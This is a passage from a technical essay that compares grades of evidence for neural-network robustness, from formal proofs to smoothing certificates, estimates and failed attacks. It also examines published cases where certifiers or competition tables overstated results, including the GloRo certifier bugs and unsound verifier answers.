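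Fixed-point arithmetic could remove the dependence on order. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, so a sum is the same in any order as long as it stays within range. Szász and colleagues cite work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) that uses fixed-point arithmetic to bound rounding errors, which would allow practically sound verification. The operator would have to deploy the fixed-point network, since the proof would not cover a floating-point version. Voráček and Hein note that an integer-only form of smoothing also avoids floating-point errors but does not support some modern architectures, including transformers.

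Another option is to verify the network's floating-point code directly. This brings the proof closer to the program that runs, but software verifiers still fail to reach a verdict on most such problems.

Developers can also test their verifiers more thoroughly without proving them correct. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the outputs lie within its computed bounds. An output outside the bounds reveals an error, but passing the check on every sample doesn't prove the bounds valid.

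Most current tools offer none of the stronger guarantees. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of 13 tools from 2026. Only PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, and only when the tool runs on a CPU rather than a GPU. None of the descriptions mentions checkable proofs for "holds" verdicts.

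## Published cases where one grade was reported as another

A result can get too strong a label in two ways. A paper may claim more than its method supports, as happened with some smoothing certificates and with a certifier for GloRo networks. Developers may also disclose a weakness that a results table then leaves out, as happened in the verification competition.

### Smoothing certificates without a theorem

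No single noise level σ suits every input. More noise could increase the largest radius that can be certified for an input far from a decision boundary, but the same noise may change the classifier's answer for an input close to one. Some papers therefore let σ vary with the input but still computed each radius with the formula for fixed noise, σΦ⁻¹(p).

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that certificates are "not justified" when the method chooses the noise level σ separately for each input. The proof behind the certificate formula compares noisy copies of the original input x₀ with noisy copies of an altered input x₁, using the same σ for both. If the method chooses a new σ at x₁, the theorem applies to a different classifier from the one used there.

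The earlier base classifier f is correct everywhere except on [0.49, 0.50]. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius at 0 is about 0.71. If the method uses σ = 0.001 at 0.495, nearly all noisy copies of 0.495 stay in the bad interval, so the smoothed classifier gives the wrong answer well inside the certified radius. A method could easily choose such a small σ. If it keeps f's own answer at each input and looks for the σ with the largest radius, it will push σ towards 0 at 0.495, because more noise would bring back the correct class.

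The proof fails at the step that identifies the worst possible base classifier. That classifier has a flat boundary when the noise is equal at both inputs. If the noise is unequal, the squared distances in the two Gaussian densities no longer cancel, and the boundary becomes a sphere. The worst classifier returns the wrong class inside the sphere if x₁ has less noise than x₀, and outside it if x₁ has more.

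This matters most for inputs with many coordinates, because σ can then be inferred from the length of a noise vector. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with σ = 0.5 the noise vectors have lengths close to 0.5 × √3072, or 27.7. About 0.1% of them are shorter than 26.6, compared with about 81% when σ = 0.475. Suppose f returns class A when the noise vector is longer than 26.6 and class B when it is shorter. With σ = 0.5, A has a probability of 0.999, for which the usual formula gives a radius of 1.55. With σ = 0.475, B is the more likely class even if the input has not moved.

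Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far σ can fall before certification becomes impossible at any distance. The table gives the lowest possible ratio of the noise at x₁ to the noise at x₀. The last column uses the highest lower bound on p that 100,000 samples can give at α = 0.001.

| Dataset | p = 0.9 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
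| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

Certifying a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999 requires that σ fall by no more than 4.7% anywhere within that distance. The real limit is stricter because these ratios apply to altered inputs arbitrarily close to the original.

Súkeník and colleagues also derived valid certificates for noise that changes slowly enough. Their design eased some of the problems of constant noise on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, though they say it needs further improvement. A published radius that no theorem supports is only an estimate, even if its p comes from a valid confidence interval, but these results don't prove that any particular published radius is too large.

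### Repairing the certificate with a memory

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, adjusted σ for each input by gradient ascent on the certified radius. This raised the best baseline's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet, without retraining any network. They stated that the usual certificate is unsound for a classifier whose σ varies with the input, and changed the classifier to make the certificates valid.

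The modified classifier stores every input it has answered, along with the answer and the certified region. It compares each new input with all the stored ones:

1. If the new input lies inside a stored region that has a different answer, the classifier returns the stored answer and shrinks the new region to fit inside the stored one.
2. If the new input lies outside that region but the two regions overlap, the classifier keeps its answer and shrinks the new region until the overlap is gone.
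3. If the answers agree, there is no conflict to resolve.

A certificate then holds for all later queries, because the classifier overrides any answer that would contradict it. But the answers now depend on the order of the queries. In the example above, if 0 arrives first, its region of radius 0.71 covers 0.495, and the classifier corrects its answer there. If 0.495 arrives first, the classifier stores the wrong answer, and the certified radius at 0 drops to 0.49.

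Two copies of the same system can disagree if they have seen different inputs, and an attacker who gains access early can make wrong answers permanent in the memory. The computation also grows with use, and a million queries require about 500 billion comparisons.

Alfarra and colleagues never found overlapping regions with different answers in their experiments, so the memory left every radius unchanged. This is weak evidence that the classifier would be robust without the memory. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by a tenth of the range in every colour value are 5.5 apart, so regions of radius 1 around them cannot overlap. An attacker would choose an input inside the region rather than another test image.

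Two papers from 2025 address the same problem. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies the noise level separately. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses different amounts of noise for different pixels, and in some versions a neural network chooses the amounts. Its main theorem assumes the noise stays fixed while the input changes, and a separate section discusses whether choosing new noise for each certificate is sound.

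Uneven noise also makes a single radius harder to interpret. Suppose the certified radius is 1 with even noise, and the method multiplies the noise by 0.5 in one coordinate and by 2 in another. If the class probabilities stay the same, the certificate covers a change of up to 0.5 in the first coordinate alone or up to 2 in the second alone. The ℓ2 radius is only 0.5, because it must hold in every direction.

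### A Lipschitz constant estimated from below

Certificates can also fail in networks that rely on a Lipschitz constant instead of noise. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, gives the certified ℓ2 radius as the winning class's lead divided by √2·L, where L is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of class scores. If L is too low, the certificate is invalid, while a value that is too high makes the radius smaller than necessary.

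Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed globally robust (GloRo) networks in 2021. Their certifier multiplies together one constant for each layer before the last, then combines the product with the last layer's weights. For a layer with weight matrix M, the right constant is the operator norm, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector.

Their program estimates this norm by power iteration. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by MᵀM and rescales it, then measures how much M stretches the result. M cannot stretch any vector by more than its operator norm, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. CLEVER's largest sampled gradient also underestimates the true maximum.

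Gram iteration approaches the operator norm of a matrix M from above. It replaces M with MᵀM several times and takes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm. It then takes repeated square roots to undo the effect of the multiplications.

Consider a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Its operator norm is 2.

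| Steps | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods converge quickly here, but only Gram iteration gives a valid bound at every step. Power iteration can also fail to converge to the correct value. If it starts from (0, 1), it returns 1 at every step. Small errors also compound with depth, so an estimate that is 2% too low in each of ten layers makes the certified radius about 22% too large.

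### Bugs in the GloRo certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) pointed out this weakness in the design and found three exploitable flaws in the program.

One failure came from a bug in how power iteration rescales its vector. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length before dividing by it. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but for very small ones 10⁻⁹ can be larger than the length. In a test network whose first layer has a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program estimated the layer's constant as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low.

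Tobler and colleagues exploited the bug using a digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no robust training. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the classifier stayed just as fragile, but the certifier's estimate became far too small. The certifier reported a "verified robust accuracy" of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified. The classifier's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 13.2%, even if those images include every one it gets wrong without an attack.

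Incorrect rescaling caused this result, not the power method's tendency to underestimate. With correct rescaling, the halving and doubling would not have distorted the method's estimate. The attack requires control of the weights. Tobler and colleagues imagine someone publishing a model online with a false claim of robustness, which users then confirm with the faulty certifier.

Another bug mishandles tied scores. To find the winning class's strongest rival, the program should exclude only the winner, but it also excludes every class that ties with it. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains, and the program certifies the input at every radius even though the input lies on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input by gradient descent. Tobler and colleagues did this for classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing)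 and CIFAR-10.

The remaining flaw comes from rounding. For a network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the program calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every input at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues reported the rescaling and tie bugs to the developers. They also wrote a new certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved it correct with the verification tool Dafny. The certifier cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, but adds a bound on the resulting error, and it rounds square roots up. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, including that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the operator norm.

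They then compared the two certifiers on networks trained with standard GloRo training. The table shows the share of test inputs for which each certifier found the network's answer stable, whether or not that answer was correct.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | GloRo certifier | Verified certifier | Time to compute the verified bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
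| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

The original GloRo figures for these networks were almost right, and part of the small gap may come from looseness in the verified bounds. Attacks on the MNIST network could not have exposed an error this small, because they left 97.46% of answers unchanged. Only computing a valid bound could show how close the figures were. Tobler and colleagues recommend keeping the original program for training and using a verified certifier for the final results.

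The verified certifier still has the gap that Murray later exploited, because its proof ignores rounding in the network.

### Proofs and searches in one column

SobolBox's developer acknowledges that its "unsat" answers are unsound. Its search finds a range of outputs that lies inside the true range, whereas a sound verifier checks a range that contains the true one.

For problems with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never returns "unsat", because a random search can't prove that a property holds everywhere. Its usual search can't prove this either, but in that mode SobolBox does return "unsat", with the caveat that the method is "unsound".

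The competition's tables drop that word and count the accepted answers with the proofs.

| Year and rule | Accepted "unsat" answers | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, no tolerance | 1,122 | 55 |
| 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 740 | 437 |
| 2026 | 204 | 2 |

SobolBox gave 1,122 "unsat" answers in 2025, the third-highest count. PyRAT, whose developers claim soundness, gave 1,074. SobolBox still finished last overall.

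The 2025 totals depend on which counterexamples count as valid. Under the tolerant rule, Kaulen and colleagues reclassified 382 of SobolBox's accepted answers as incorrect. Some of these may have been real mistakes hidden by rounding on the organizers' computer, and others may have been true properties with a margin below 10⁻⁶. α,β-CROWN's count was the same under both rules, so it did not return "holds" for any of the 382. That doesn't show which explanation is right, because a true property with such a small margin is also very hard to prove.

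The figure of 2 for 2026 can't be compared with the 437, because only exact violations led to penalties that year. But the 2026 results allow a better check on the 204 accepted answers, because 195 of them came from four benchmarks in which α,β-CROWN settled every property without a penalty. If SobolBox had been wrong on one of these, α,β-CROWN's counterexample would normally have exposed the error. The 195 properties therefore almost certainly hold, but the evidence for this comes from α,β-CROWN's proofs rather than SobolBox's answers.

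The other nine accepted answers concern networks that generate images of a car at a chosen distance. SobolBox's two incorrect results were also on this benchmark, and the penalties left it with −110 points. It still has nine properties in the "Verified" column, while α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT have eight each, so a reader who looked only at that column would conclude that SobolBox was the best verifier.

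The results for NNV raise a similar question because its developers choose a method for each benchmark, and one option is a probabilistic, conformal mode. Ladner and colleagues list 1,028 "unsat" answers for NNV in 2026 and 632 for n2v, its Python successor, which also has such a mode. The tables do not separate answers by method, so readers cannot tell how many of these answers, if any, are probabilistic.

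The number may not be small. In 2025, NNV returned "holds" for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 127 of that year's 200 properties and found counterexamples for 33, while NNV returned "holds" for 93. If the two years' properties were similar, a sound method could not have confirmed 190 in 2025, because too many of them would have been false. But the totals don't show which of NNV's methods produced the 190 answers.

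A high count can also come from a tool that is meant to be sound. In 2026, ACT returned "holds" for all 200 properties of the vision-transformer benchmark, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Marabou's perfect score on an earlier version of this benchmark turned out to be based on unsound results. No tool found a counterexample to any of ACT's answers, so they may all be right. But ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks were incorrect, so this score deserves a separate check.

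The competition could avoid much of this confusion by putting unsound and probabilistic "unsat" answers in brackets, without changing how it scores them. Brau and colleagues use similar notation in a table of defences, where formal verification gets a plain tick for certification and randomized smoothing gets a tick in brackets.

### Recurring substitutions

The same few substitutions account for these cases and for several from earlier sections.

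| What the evidence supported | What people took it to show | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about one classifier | A guarantee for a different classifier | Fixed-noise radii used with varying noise |
| An extreme value found by a search | A bound that covers every input | Power iteration, CLEVER, SobolBox |
| No counterexample from the attacks tried | Robustness | Defences that later fell to stronger attacks |
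| A limit on the share of inputs that fail | No input fails | A conformal "unsat" counted as "Verified" |
| An error rate for one step | An error rate for the final result | RoMA's normality test |
| A correct method on paper | A correct program | GloRo's rescaling and tie bugs |

A useful check on a numerical method is whether stopping it early could make a network look more robust than it is. Gram iteration and branch and bound can only understate robustness when stopped early, but power iteration, attacks and SobolBox's search can overstate it, so their results need some other argument before they are called bounds. The check can miss mistakes, such as applying the fixed-noise radius formula to a classifier whose noise varies. This can appear to pass because the radius tends to shrink when the evaluator draws fewer samples, but the formula is invalid for such a classifier regardless of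 the number of samples.

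## Whether the grades form a single ranking

All of these substitutions made weak evidence look stronger, which suggests that the grades run from best to worst. The argument for such a ranking has four premises:

1. A proof excludes more error than a probabilistic certificate, which may be false with probability α.
2. A probabilistic certificate excludes more error than a statistical estimate, because nobody has limited the estimate's error.
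3. A statistical estimate excludes more error than a failed attack, because it at least puts a number on the risk.
4. Evidence that excludes more error is better evidence.

The higher grade is certain to be the better evidence only under conditions missing from the argument for a single ranking, and estimates and failed attacks have no fixed order.

### A proof for a small network and a certificate for a large one

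Two pieces of evidence may concern different properties or different classifiers. For example, α,β-CROWN proved for 27.81% of TinyImageNet test images that a CNN-7 network gives the correct class everywhere within an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports a certified accuracy of 24.0% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 2, and each of its certificates has a small chance of being wrong. The CNN-7 is a small network, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls its design standard in this field. The ImageNet classifier is far larger and chooses among 1,000 classes instead of 200.

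Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a rule for converting a radius from one norm to another. If an input has d coordinates, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers every ℓ∞ change smaller than r/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an ℓ2 radius of 2 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to about 1.3/255. The smoothing certificate therefore covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1/255, and also some changes that the proof's region excludes, such as moving one colour value across its full range. It supports a stronger property than the proof does, although it is a lower grade of evidence.

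Neither result can replace the other, because the proof covers only the CNN-7 and the certificate covers only the smoothed ImageNet classifier, not its base classifier run without noise. The available grade often depends on the size of the network. In Li and colleagues' survey, complete methods scaled up to CIFAR-10, other deterministic methods to TinyImageNet, and only smoothing to ImageNet. Verifiers have improved since then, and the 2026 competition includes an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, though Ladner and colleagues note that some of the properties to be verified allow only a single pixel to change.

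One can reasonably defend the ranking as meant only for evidence about the same property of the same classifier. But then a higher grade is no longer "always" better, and a reader must compare the claims before comparing the grades.

### An error chance of 0.001 and the chance of a bug

Suppose a proof and a probabilistic certificate support the same claim. The proof has no α, but the verifier that produced it may have a bug, as several have had. If more than one in 1,000 of the verifier's "holds" verdicts are false, a certificate with α = 0.001 could be safer.

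The competition's results can't rule this out even for good tools. Ladner and colleagues list 1,947 accepted "holds" verdicts and no incorrect results on the main benchmarks for vibecheck, the runner-up. If these were a random sample of its verdicts and the organizers had caught every mistake, the zero-failure bound would still allow an error rate of up to 0.15%.

The best reply is that smoothing certifiers can have bugs too. If b is the chance that a bug makes the proof false, and c is the corresponding chance for the smoothing certifier, the right comparison is between b and α + c. If the software is equally reliable, the proof is less likely to be false. The reply is stronger when a separate program has checked the proof, because bugs in the verifier then no longer matter. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that such a checker may need only a few hundred lines of human-written code.

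This reply supports the premise only for proofs that someone has checked, and most verifiers don't supply checkable proofs. CERTIFY may also be more reliable than a modern branch-and-bound verifier, because it is much simpler. In addition, the evaluator can lower α. If all the noisy copies get the same class, cutting α from 0.001 to one in a billion takes only three times as many samples for the same radius. An unchecked proof from a complicated program is therefore not necessarily safer than a smoothing certificate with a very small α.

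The premise that a probabilistic certificate excludes more error than an estimate is safer, because it follows from the definitions when both concern the same quantity. But an estimate can still be closer to the truth than a bound, as the estimate from 100 passing samples was for network B. Someone who wants a best guess may therefore prefer the estimate, though only the bound gives a guarantee.

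Some evidence also falls between the grades. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces the thousands of model runs behind a smoothing certificate with a single run, but its guarantees are "marginal", meaning that they hold on average over inputs rather than for each one. Such a guarantee may be enough for someone who processes a million images, though it gives less assurance about any particular image.

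### Estimates and failed attacks

A favourable result rules out the networks on which the method would have found a failure. Estimates would therefore rank above failed attacks only if sampling caught every failure that an attack catches. Network B is consistent with this ranking, since random sampling can find the counterexample that PGD from x = 0 misses.

The reverse also happens. Consider a network with 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the margin

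h(x) = 99.5 − (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀).

The margin is 0 or less only when nearly all the inputs are close to 1, in a corner that makes up about one part in 10^218 of the region. Random sampling will almost certainly miss this corner, so the estimated failure rate will be 0%. PGD finds it easily because the gradient points towards it from everywhere. The margin at the corner is −0.5.

Estimates and attacks can each miss a failure that the other would catch, so neither ranks above the other. They also have different purposes, since an estimate measures how often failures occur and an attack tests whether one exists. A better search makes an attack more useful, and Li and colleagues point out that an attack guaranteed to find any existing counterexample would be a complete verifier.

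The grades form only a partial order. For the same property of the same classifier, and if the software works correctly, a proof gives better grounds for a guarantee than a probabilistic certificate, and both give better grounds than an estimate or a failed attack. Estimates and failed attacks have no general order between them.

### How existing schemes classify evidence

Li and colleagues sort verification methods along two axes: complete or incomplete, and deterministic or probabilistic. They know of no method that is both complete and probabilistic. Their definition of verification excludes estimates with no α, and they treat attacks as a separate line of research.

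In the overview of its series on neural network robustness, ISO/IEC (2021) distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. It uses "empirical" in an unusual sense, to cover field trials, observation and expert judgement, whose results may not be reproducible. It doesn't rank the three classes, because they serve different purposes. Statistical methods measure how many defective units a system produces, formal methods check whether it always stays within its safety bounds, and empirical methods assess whether its observed behaviour is satisfactory. ISO/IEC expects evaluators to combine them.

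The later parts of the series cover formal and statistical methods in more detail. ISO/IEC (2023) lists a proof, a counterexample and an inconclusive result as the possible outcomes of a formal method. These correspond to "holds", "violated" and "unknown". The draft on statistical methods, ISO/IEC (2025), includes multilevel splitting, estimates of Lipschitz constants and gradient attacks such as PGD. It recommends using the Lipschitz estimates only to compare models, not as an absolute measure of robustness. ISO/IEC lists this part as under development, with voting on the draft closed.

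*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a single ranking, with verifier levels from 0 to 10. Levels 4 and 5 are fuzzing, in which a tool keeps adjusting its test inputs to provoke a failure. Level 6 is sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 7 adds a directed search, possibly guided by gradients, and Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only Levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

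The level descriptions don't name most of the methods in the table below, so the last column gives the closest match.

| Evidence | Li and colleagues | ISO/IEC | *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-and-bound proof | Complete, deterministic | Formal | Level 9 |
| Proof from interval bounds | Incomplete, deterministic | Formal | Level 9 |
| Smoothing certificate | Incomplete, probabilistic | No clear place | Level 8 or 9 |
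| Multilevel splitting | Outside the scheme | Statistical | Level 6 |
| Failed gradient attack | Outside the scheme | Statistical | Level 5 or 7 |

The schemes differ most in how they classify attacks. Li and colleagues do not count them as verification, the ISO/IEC draft puts them in the same class as estimates, and the levels place some searches below sampling and others above it. Smoothing fits badly in two of the schemes because it combines a theorem with a sample. The ISO/IEC series has separate parts for formal and statistical methods, and Level 9 does not allow for a bound that is wrong with probability α.

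*The Gold in Bias* (2026) argues that the field still lacks a framework for the strength of evidence across different kinds of AI. It proposes two scales, one for internal validity and one for external validity, which includes how well the results carry over to real use. It places traditional AI systems at about level 3 on the internal scale and 2 on the external one, and generative systems at 2 and 3. Neither kind is ahead on both scales, so putting them in a single ranking would require deciding how much each scale counts.

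### Whether a certificate implies security

Even a correct proof may support less than its readers want to conclude. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A stable answer can still be wrong, and a certificate doesn't show whether somebody altered the input before the classifier received it, since an altered input can also be certified.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers, and they recommend showing certified radii only to trusted users. Someone who sees a radius of 2 knows that smaller changes won't work and can search further out. They add that attackers may use changes that the norm doesn't describe well, such as rotating an image. They worry most that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other protections. They support this with argument and a comparison to privacy guarantees, but don't measure how users respond.

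In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue for certifying robustness in ℓp norms, such as ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. No attack within the stated radius ε, including a future one, can break a correct certificate. Their proof that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under such attacks assumes that inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart and that a change of up to ε never alters the true label.

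Their argument also covers inputs that arrive after deployment. Suppose an attacker moves x₀ by at most ε to get x, and the system certifies its answer at x for a radius of ε. Since x₀ lies within that radius, the classifier gives x₀ the same answer. The attack therefore didn't change the answer, although the system can't detect whether an attack took place.

Cullen and colleagues accept this reasoning for an attacker known to stay within ε, so the dispute is about whether real attackers stay within it. Suppose we again extend network B beyond its region, so that it is correct below 0.99 and wrong from there on, and the system receives x = 3. The network's answer is wrong, and a verifier can prove that this answer stays the same for every input within a distance of 2. That certificate is the same however far attackers can move an input. If they can move it by at most 1, the original was between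 2 and 4, and the network already got it wrong. If they can move it by 3, the original may have been 0, which the network gets right.

*MRCert* (2026) describes the first case for attacks that alter one patch of an image. When the original prediction is already wrong, an attacker can produce a wrong prediction that still gets a certificate. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer at run time, which no current method comes close to providing. An attack within the threat model can't have changed a certified prediction, but the prediction may have been wrong from the start. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* therefore claims too much when it says that a certified prediction "can be trusted" within its threat model.

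Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers need not stay within a norm bound. They defend resistance to small changes as a minimal requirement for safety-critical uses, which is compatible with Cullen and colleagues' view that such resistance is not sufficient. One successful attack outside the certified region is more informative about the security of a whole system than thousands of valid proofs inside it.

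### What a complete claim states

A claim needs to include any detail whose omission would let two different findings share the same wording.

| Detail | Findings that sound alike without it |
|---|---|
| Property | The correct class within an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, or the original class within an ℓ2 radius of 1/255 |
| Object | A result for the base classifier f, or for the smoothed classifier g |
| Grade | A proof, or an attack that found nothing |
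| α and the number of claims | One certificate at α = 0.001, or 500 of them |
| Share of unknowns | 60% proved and 40% refuted, or 60% proved and 40% timed out |
| Arithmetic | A result for the network on paper, or for a single-precision program |

*GenOS* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, includes several of these details in its certificates. Each certificate records whether each check is sound, has a stated limit on false approvals, or has no support. Combining two certificates adds their probabilities of statistical failure.

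Consider a vague claim: "Our TinyImageNet classifier is verified, with 28% robust accuracy." Using the 2026 results for the CNN-7, and assuming as before that every image without a proof or a timeout had a counterexample, a complete version would be:

With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved for 2,781 of 10,000 TinyImageNet test images that our CNN-7 gives the correct class for every input within an ℓ∞ distance of 1/255. It timed out on 236 images and refuted the property for the other 6,983, so robust accuracy on these 10,000 images is between 27.81% and 30.17%. The proofs apply to the network itself and do not depend on random sampling, so α is 0 for all of them. They assume exact arithmetic, so they do not cover rounding errors in the deployed program.

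The longer version replaces "28% robust accuracy" with a range and shows that the proofs don't cover rounding errors. For a smoothing result, the statement about α would matter more. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test covered 500 images at α = 0.001. If the noise is independent for each image, the chance that at least one certificate is false could be as high as 39%.
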